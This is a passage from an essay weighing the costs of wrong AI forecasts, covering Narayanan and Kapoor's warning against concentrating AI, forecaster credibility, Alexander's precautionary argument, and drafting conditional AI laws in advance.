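Acting on a mistaken forecast can do harm. Hospitals that followed Geoffrey Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists would now have too few of them. A student who quits a degree because she expects AI to take every job by 2028 may regret it if the jobs are still there.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry about larger mistakes of this kind. They argue that trying to keep powerful AI from most people, for fear of superintelligence, would concentrate it in a few companies and governments. That would reduce competition and leave society more vulnerable if one of them failed or abused its power. If AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, such policies would create these dangers to guard against one that didn't exist. They recommend making society more resilient instead, for example by strengthening its defences against the misuse of AI.

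False alarms also make forecasters less credible. In the example at the start, one miss halves the odds that a forecaster is calibrated. People who hear only "AI by 2027" will count a miss against her if it doesn't arrive, even if she gave it a 40% chance. If human-level AI then looks likely for 2032, fewer people may listen. Forecasters can limit the damage by publishing the probability that nothing will happen as prominently as their most likely date.

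Alexander emphasises the cost of being unprepared. Replying to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, he agreed that technology has generally been an excellent bet, but argued that nobody should stake everything on one bet, however good. A society can recover from wasting money on a precaution, but not from extinction. He didn't conclude that people should never build advanced AI, and said a world in which nobody ever tried would be depressing.

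Someone who can wait for better evidence may be able to avoid both errors. A government could draft restrictions now and introduce them only if AI passed an agreed test, such as an independent finding that it had doubled the pace of research at several companies. This works only if there is enough time to act between the warning and the danger. If drafting a law takes two years and AI goes from automating research to far exceeding human experts in one, a government that waits for proof before drafting will act too late. Drafting the law in advance takes few resources and lets the government respond within months.
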